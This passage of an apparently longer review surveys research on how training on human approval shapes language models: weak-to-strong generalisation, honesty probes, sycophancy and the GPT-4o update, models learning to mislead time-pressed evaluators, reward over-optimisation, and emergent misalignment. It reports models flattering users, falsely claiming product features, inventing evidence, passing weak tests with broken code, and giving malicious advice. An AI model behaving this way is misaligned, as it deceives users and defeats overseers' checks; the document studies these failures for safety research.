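where the ceiling is the score of the copy with correct labels. In one of their smaller experiments, an old image classifier labelled photographs for a stronger vision model. The supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or about 42%. A student that copied every answer would recover nothing.

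The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered about a quarter of the gap when trained by the weakest supervisor, and often more than half when trained by better ones. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered close to none of it. Reward models usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

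"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports that a student model trained on a weaker model's labels recovered about a quarter of the performance gap between the weaker model and a student trained on correct labels. This rose to nearly 80% with an added term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. No method worked on every task.

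The students did copy some errors. Students trained on the labels alone often agreed with their supervisor at a rate above the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of its mistakes. Where the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory, that a strong model should not train for too long on weak labels.

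Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, but they may just have been bad at predicting a small model's mistakes, since they had learned from human text and not from the outputs of small models. They would be much better at predicting a person's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, so that copying it required no skill. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to under 5%.

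The kind of error mattered as much as the number of errors. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the student learned to ignore the noise and was far more accurate than its labels, but it barely improved on the supervisor when it could easily predict the errors. Shared misconceptions such as the glass myth are predictable errors.

Later work tries to identify the bad labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors with systematic biases and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels are most harmful when the data changes. It trains a small network on a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, to estimate which labels can be trusted.

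### What a model represents and what it says

These experiments measure whether a student answers correctly, which is different from whether it says what it represents, since an honest model can be mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates the two by comparing what a model says with what it appears to believe. In 2026 Anthropic used MASK scenarios in a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples of honest and dishonest behaviour from eight model families. The researchers ask a question neutrally to establish the model's belief, then apply pressure and check whether the model contradicts it. Under pressure, models do contradict facts that they state correctly when asked neutrally.

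Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured the effect of training by comparing Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Their simulated shop resembles the vault in that the assistant sees some or all of a product's features, while the customer sees only the price. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the share of answers claiming it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

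Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs separately, from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. Those beliefs had not deteriorated in the same way, so they conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. This is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction can make a model's claims diverge from the information it has. It is weaker evidence about hidden knowledge, because the measured "belief" is also an output, obtained by asking in another format.

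Probes avoid that difficulty. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's activations. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with measures based on a model's outputs, such as the probability it gives to its answer being true. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of right and wrong answers. On ordinary questions, both methods scored about equally well, at over 0.9. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the output measures scored 0.44 to 0.64 and the probes 0.80 to 0.94. A model may therefore repeat a myth with confidence while its activations still distinguish the myth from the truth.

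This doesn't necessarily mean the model "knows better", because the probes were trained on correct labels and may have learned what popular myths sound like. A method that finds such a direction without labels scored much lower, at 0.54 to 0.85. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises a similar doubt. Its probes recovered the correct answer to a sum even when the model gave a wrong one, but they may have read the numbers from the activations and learned to do part of the arithmetic themselves.

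Some of the apparent gap also comes from a badly placed cut-off. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that this accounted for most of the probes' advantage in its tests. A model that gives wrong answers a 70% chance of being correct and right answers a 90% chance will endorse all of them if the cut-off is 50%. Moving the cut-off to 80% separates them without examining the model's internals. A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the result on misconceptions, where the output measures often failed to rank right answers above wrong ones.

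In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes of a model's internal state could detect when it was reasoning from corrupted intermediate results, but the model did not use this information when asked how sure it was. Its stated confidence depended on whether its final answer looked plausible.

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a forum post, reports experiments in which training on honest answers to checkable questions did not teach a general habit of honesty. The experimenters trained models to give either true or false final answers, for example about whether a text's author was male or female, and then gave them unrelated tests, including questions on subjects that the Chinese state censors. The training changed the models' answers on these tests, but in the same way whether they had learned to give true answers or false ones.

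### When nobody has the answers

If human labels teach a model to predict people, developers could try to train without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on those labels. The researchers used it to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, this version scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's usual human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

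Labels can be consistent and still track the wrong thing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels, as well as probes trained on easy labelled statements and then applied to harder questions, which is the naive strategy on a small scale. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with a solution chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points.

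Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The methods appear to find whichever feature is most prominent in the model, and on many subjects a group's beliefs may be more prominent than the truth. The methods were also overconfident, assigning about as much confidence to political value judgements as to solutions to mathematics problems. Combining methods helped somewhat, but not reliably.

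Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct answers, as did the researchers in every experiment described here. Burns and colleagues often checked their methods against true labels while developing them, although they held back their largest model and about half the language tasks. The probes that did best on misconceptions learned from true labels. Developers would have no true labels for training or checking on a question that no person can answer.

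Researchers can also test only questions whose answers people know, and those answers have probably appeared in pretraining text. A student that outperforms its supervisor may therefore be a translator, or it may be predicting what a better-informed person would write. Either would say that old glass does not flow. The experiment with photographs partly avoids this problem because the vision model had learned from unlabelled images, but people still knew what the photographs showed. The two kinds of model would give different answers only where every person would be wrong or unsure, and nobody could score the test in those cases. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. The method could be inadequate from the start, and its developers might not find out until it failed catastrophically.

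## What does optimising for human approval do to real models?

When people know the right answers, researchers can measure how optimising for approval changes what a model tells them. A fault in human judgement can pass into the reward model's scores, as the window example showed, and optimising a policy against those scores can amplify it. Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when optimisation increases sycophancy, then traced the cause to the raters' choices.

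### When does optimisation increase agreement?

Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by the weight e^(βr) and divides by the average weight, Z. For a single prompt, it follows that

P(agree) after training − P(agree) before = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is the average of A · e^(βr) over the base policy's answers, minus the average of A times the average of the weight e^(βr). Since Z is always positive, agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing answers have larger weights on average than corrections.

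In the window example at β = 1, the average of A · e^r is 0.448, the average of A is 0.1 and the average weight is 2.55. The covariance is therefore 0.448 − 0.1 × 2.55 = 0.193. Dividing by 2.55 gives 0.076, which is the rise from 10% to 17.6% calculated earlier.

Under weak optimisation, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr and the condition becomes simpler. If the base policy agrees with probability p, then

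change in P(agree) ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Agreement gets a reward of 1.5. Corrections average 0.78, because for every seven tactful ones, which get 1.0, there are two blunt ones, which get 0. The gap of 0.72 predicts a rise of 0.65 percentage points at β = 0.1, close to the exact figure of 0.66. Part of the gap comes from the raters' dislike of bluntness, since it would be 0.5 if every correction were tactful. Raters who object to rudeness can therefore make a model more sycophantic without intending to.

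Because of the factor p(1 − p), weak optimisation has little effect on a base policy that almost never agrees. Suppose the policy agreed with the glass myth once in a thousand answers, with the same scores and the same mix of corrections. Agreement would rise to only about 0.2% at β = 1, but to 16% at β = 10. A model's initial confidence in the facts therefore protects it much better against weak optimisation than against strong optimisation.

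### Which faults in the raters' choices matter?

To find out where the reward gap comes from, Shapira and colleagues look only at comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs drawn from the base policy. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, this measure of bias equals the gap in average reward. In the window example, the log-odds are 0.5 when the correction is tactful and 1.5 when it is blunt, and their average, weighted seven to two, is again 0.72. If the formula fits only roughly, the bias must be large enough to outweigh the error in the fit.

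Very weak optimisation can make a model agree less even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 0.5% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.16, so very weak optimisation reduces agreement. Above a β of about 0.14, optimisation makes the model agree more than it did before training, because the crude answers have become rare and the remaining agreeing answers outscore the corrections. The average log-odds are therefore a reliable guide only to the first small step of training.

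Raters might favour agreement because an agreeing answer can feel more supportive, even when they know it is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who believes that glass flows would then judge the reply to their own claim, whereas an independent rater is less likely to hold that belief. Nobody has yet directly compared ratings by prompt writers with ratings by independent raters.

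### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing tests and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In other prompts, the user asked whether the model was sure of an answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

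The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better, and it was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Some of the measured gap may reflect style, because the two sets of instructions could have produced answers that differed in tone and length, and the researchers did not control for either.

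They next tested whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. They drew N answers from a Llama 3 model trained by imitation and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The same reward model had sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so the theory made this outcome likely. But the gap was measured on answers that other models had been instructed to write, and it still predicted how selection changed the answers that the Llama model wrote without such instructions. A version of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version trained only by imitation.

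### Can developers subtract the bias?

Shapira and colleagues propose to lower the reward of agreeing answers by just enough to stop optimisation from making them more common. On prompts that contain a false belief, the corrected reward is

r(y) − λ · A(y), where λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections))

At β = 1 in the window example, the average weights are 4.48 and 2.34, so λ is 0.65 and the score for agreement falls from 1.5 to 0.85. The ideal policy then agrees 10% of the time, as the base policy did, but it corrects tactfully in 81% of answers and bluntly in only 9%, which keeps much of the improvement in manners. By the raters' original scores, the average reward drops from 1.01 to 0.96 because the policy agrees less often than they wanted. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, this one is closest in KL divergence to the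 policy uncorrected RLHF would produce.

The correction requires an agreement detector, and agreement is harder to detect when users imply a view without stating it, as they often do. A detector may mistake a soft endorsement for neutrality, and a model optimised against it could learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses. Developers must also know which beliefs are false, or they will penalise a model for agreeing with true ones, such as that pitch flows. If the raters lacked that knowledge, someone else has to supply it. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt takes a lot of computation, while a single value for all prompts prevents an increase only on average. The correction also doesn't reduce the base policy's own 10%.

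Shapira and colleagues derived this correction but did not train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who earlier found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a program selected the best of N answers. No one has measured how much of RLHF's wider benefit a model would keep under the minimal correction.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version.

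OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains such models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

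A calculation shows how changing the reward weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores every correction 1 and agreement 0, while user feedback scores them 0.78 and 1.5 on average. If the reward is a weighted average of the two signals, it favours correction until user feedback has 58% of the weight, and agreement beyond that. A developer who raised this weight in steps would see nothing alarming for some time, because weak optimisation would still reduce agreement, but more slowly.

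The users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down had also written the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias in this arrangement. OpenAI's checks before release partly repeated the problem. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but this measured much the same approval that training had rewarded. The model also did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

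OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of each change. The episode is therefore good evidence that a major developer can increase sycophancy by accident and miss it, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was the main cause. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

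### Errors that raters share

When developers use paid raters instead of users, they usually check whether the raters agree. This catches carelessness, but it misses mistakes that the raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that working conditions could cause such mistakes. Raters often work for the same few contractors, on similar schedules, and some may spend their shifts reading about violence or self-harm. Under prolonged strain, they might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort.

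Suppose raters make a fraction f of their choices in this state, and the state raises the probability that they choose the comforting answer by δ. Their overall preference then shifts by f · δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The reward model learns a difference of 0.12 between the two answers, which at β = 10 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3.

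Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove such a shift, because the errors all point the same way. If raters' judgements are also correlated, the developers have less information than they think. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard formula for clustered surveys gives

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

independent raters. Testing the reward model on comparisons held back from training would not expose the bias either, if the same raters made those comparisons.

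Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and nobody has shown that this strain changed the preferences used to train a language model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for its effects in the models. If strain has had this effect, a model should be unusually quick to validate distressed users and slow to redirect them, while its tone on neutral questions stays ordinary. But a developer might have chosen that manner deliberately, so establishing the cause would require records of the raters' work or a controlled experiment.

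### Wrong answers that look right

Raters can also make mistakes because they lack time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches a model to exploit this. They trained a Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another model to write programs. For the passages, they used two reward models in turn, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's judgements of such arguments. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check code.

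They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes for each program. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their outputs more often. The last two columns of the table cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
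|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the first model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The second wrote tangled programs that failed the full tests but often passed every test the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

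Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the three researchers ran the original code themselves, the model learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

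Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chat preferences, a newer Llama model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again left out part of the text, accuracy barely improved but did not fall. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's answers, which may have encouraged dense code.

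In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defended the design by pointing out that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts and that real raters have no time to check a long article. The second point has some merit, because developers do want models to do work that raters cannot fully check. But the original model could not have found most of the answers. The experiment is best read as showing what RLHF does when neither the model nor its grader has the facts, and its figures shouldn't be taken as typical of RLHF.

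The repaired experiment is also evidence for optimising for approval. The model had already learned by imitation, and a reward based on general human preferences then raised its accuracy by 23 percentage points without anyone writing better example answers. Once the passage was available, a correct answer was easier to defend than a false one, so approval mostly matched truth. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They think the danger is greater with feedback from users than from paid raters.

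### When the reward model stops tracking its raters

The failures described so far came mostly from flaws in people's judgements, which the reward model learned accurately. A reward model can also predict those judgements wrongly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy exploits such errors. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

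The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. This decline is called over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, the gold score closely followed

best of n answers: d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b · log d)

Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for selections from up to 60,000.

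Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both following bell curves of the same spread. An answer with a proxy score two points above average would then have an expected gold score one point above average, and an answer four points above would have an expected gold score two points above. The gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy score, but it would keep rising. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must be worst among the answers it rates highest.

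Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The widely used KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not the penalty was applied. Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might give a different result.

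These experiments also allow a comparison with imitation, because every language model was first fine-tuned on human-written example answers. The gold score at first rose above that starting point, so moderate optimisation produced answers that the simulated raters scored higher than those of a model trained by imitation alone.

The pattern has held up since 2022, including for methods such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits how often GPT-4 prefers answers from models trained with these methods, and that penalising long answers does not solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation is consistent across methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round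 helps less than the one before.

The fit in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) is rougher evidence than the original experiments because it uses GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score.

How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified setting in which answers' true rewards follow a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the base policy, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

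√(min(log M, K))

Until K reaches log M, the policy can still learn more from the comparisons. Beyond that point, further optimisation mostly exploits the proxy's errors. Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues checked this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach closely followed the predicted curve, which explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the curve still needs testing on models trained by reinforcement learning and with human raters.

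In practice, developers have no gold model they can use to decide when to stop optimising. Even one that predicted their raters perfectly would protect only against the reward model's mistakes, not the raters' own.

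## Does it matter whether the same behaviour is taught by imitation or by reward?

Most of the models in these experiments learned by imitation before they were optimised for approval, so a fault in the finished model could come from either stage. To find out what the training signal contributes, researchers need to teach the same behaviour by both methods and compare the results.

Few studies isolate the effect of teaching the same behaviour by reward instead of imitation. Besides replacing examples with scores, reinforcement learning usually trains the model on its own answers instead of somebody else's, gives it several attempts at each question, and uses its wrong answers as well as its right ones. An experiment that changes all of these at once cannot show which change mattered. Most of the research measures reasoning skill, and only a handful of experiments concern honesty, values or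 willingness to do harm.

### Does imitation only memorise?

The widely repeated slogan that imitation memorises while reinforcement learning generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compared the two on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, a Llama model had to combine the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", but had to use relative ones such as "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules.

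The table gives the share of card problems solved, or of navigation steps taken correctly, under the new rules:

| Task | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

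Reinforcement learning helped only slightly on the card task. Most of the gap between the two methods arose because imitation destroyed an ability the model already had. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed some imitation first, to give the model's answers a stable format.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked for the cause of the collapse. They repeated the card game with two other models and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. When the test prompt renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4, a Qwen model trained by imitation solved none of the puzzles. When the prompt renamed the moves but the scoring program accepted only the old words, the model solved 93%. It could still play, but it ignored the move names in the prompt, which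 had never changed in training.

This resembles the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. "Write up, down, left or right" and "use the names in the prompt" had fitted the training examples equally well, and the model learned the first. The remedy was also similar. Lin and colleagues gave the moves random names in each training example and varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The results for the Qwen model were:

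| Test | Answers only | Varied prompts | Worked reasoning | Both | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban as in training | 98% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Moves renamed 1 to 4 | 0% | 89% | 80% | 98% | 69% |
| Larger grid with two boxes | 19% | 9% | 28% | 40% | 10% |
| Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | 6% | 7% | 86% | 89% | 80% |
| Five cards instead of four | 0% | 1% | 26% | 29% | 22% |

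Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed moves. They did not help with harder puzzles or with card values absent from training, both of which required worked reasoning.

The comparison is not quite even. The worked reasoning came from a model already trained on the same task by reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct solutions. They also report each method's best checkpoint on these tests. Reinforcement learning still did better in one case, when a Llama model had to use five cards (37% against 23%). The experiment shows that imitation can pass on what reinforcement learning has found, but doesn't show that imitation would have found it alone.

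The amount of data matters too. Reinforcement learning may use eight attempts at each question, while imitation uses a single correct answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, removed this difference by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with similar amounts of data for each method, then testing it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitating about 15,000 correct answers did less well. Imitation caught up when it used as many answers as reinforcement learning had, about 138,000, even though about 98,000 of them were wrong. The wrong answers may have helped because many of their steps were correct. The researchers think the skill carried over because the larger datasets also contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem.

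Training on a mixture with 10% of its answers from a larger model worked better than reinforcement learning, but the other 90% again came from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the original gap may also have been due to format. A model that imitated one answer per question from the larger model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below chance for a test with up to ten options per question.

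Other evidence still favours reinforcement learning. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compared the two methods using the same models and the same tasks, which involved finding the best explanation for some observations. One version of each model learned to imitate synthetic reasoning, and the other was rewarded for correct answers. Reinforcement learning did better on every new task with one model and on 9 of 11 with another. But this may be only because the synthetic reasoning was a poor example to imitate.

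Imitation can also look worse than it is if training stops too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long worked reasoning. Its scores on several other subjects fell at first and recovered only after repeated passes through the data. After eight passes, its scores had risen from 44% to 63% on a science test and from 38% to 55% on a programming test. Weaker models given the same examples tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its benefits.

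Ren and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but they found a side effect that tests of reasoning would miss. The trained models became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after writing in their reasoning that the purpose was educational. The loss of safety was much smaller when the training data contained the same solutions without the reasoning. A method that generalises better can therefore spread an unwanted disposition along with a skill.

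### Staying close to the starting model

The usual explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage is that the model trains on its own answers. Suppose developers accept any correction of the glass myth, and training starts from the same base policy as before. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model already gives. If it removes agreement and keeps tactful and blunt corrections in proportion, the reverse KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.105. A model that imitates an expert who is always blunt ends at a divergence of 1.61, because the base policy was blunt only 20% of the time. Both models always correct the myth, but the imitator ends much further from the base policy. Because the same parameters produce its answers to every other question, it may lose other abilities as a result.

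Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove a version of this for binary right-or-wrong rewards. Under certain conditions on the available policies, reinforcement learning converges on the fully correct policy closest to the starting one, even without a KL penalty. They also taught a small Qwen model mathematics, science and software tool use by each method. At the same score on the new task, the models trained by imitation had lost more of their earlier skills. The forward KL divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot, explaining 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a toy problem with handwritten digits.

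Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. A method that imitated only the model's own correct answers behaved like full reinforcement learning, while one that used good and bad answers from outside sources behaved like ordinary imitation. The result therefore depended on whether the model had written the answers itself. In the toy problem, they also calculated which correct labels lay closest to the starting model. A network that imitated those labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This is among the best evidence that the difference comes from the data and not from the use of a reward.

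It is less certain how much the distance itself explains. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. That accounts for about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation. When imitation is written as reinforcement learning, it gives a reward of 1 for reproducing the example exactly and 0 for anything else, then divides by the probability the model assigns to the example. An answer with a probability of 1% therefore gets 50 times the weight of one with 50%. Wu and colleagues cancel this by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's current probability. On five mathematics tests, ordinary imitation raised a small Qwen model's average score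 from 15.9 to 18.0, and the corrected version raised it to 31.6. However, the correction would slow learning when the examples are meant to teach answers the model currently gives a low probability, such as a refutation of the glass myth that it rates at only 1%.

A training method that changes the starting model as little as possible also preserves its faults. Huang and Cai found that many models give in to users before post-training begins, and such a method would leave much of that tendency in place unless the reward counteracted it.

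### Bad advice from examples and from scores

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether reward would have the same effect. They first extended the imitation experiment. They generated 6,000 user requests in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malice or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

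Training the model on wrong answers in any one of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers did not. For instance, after training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

For the reward version, the researchers used o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A grader rewarded inaccurate advice or insecure code in four subjects, while a second grader rewarded accurate answers for comparison. Models rewarded for bad answers grew more misaligned as training went on, and in many subjects the effect was considerable. (Rewarding a model for cheating on real programming tasks produced more deception but not this general malice.)

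Wang and colleagues point out that a score contains far less information than a complete answer. A malicious model's answers could pass on its character through many small details, but a grader's score cannot. The broad change must therefore be easy to reach from what the model has already learned. Some of o3-mini's reasoning supports this. After training on bad advice, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona" or took names such as "AntiGPT".

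The researchers looked for such a character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features before and after training the model to imitate bad answers, then strengthened or weakened each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. The feature with the greatest influence normally responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature became more active when just 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models' answers to the test questions showed no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

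This is probably because pretraining teaches a model to write as many kinds of character, and training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Both imitation and reward can do this. The effect was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by insecure code, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%.

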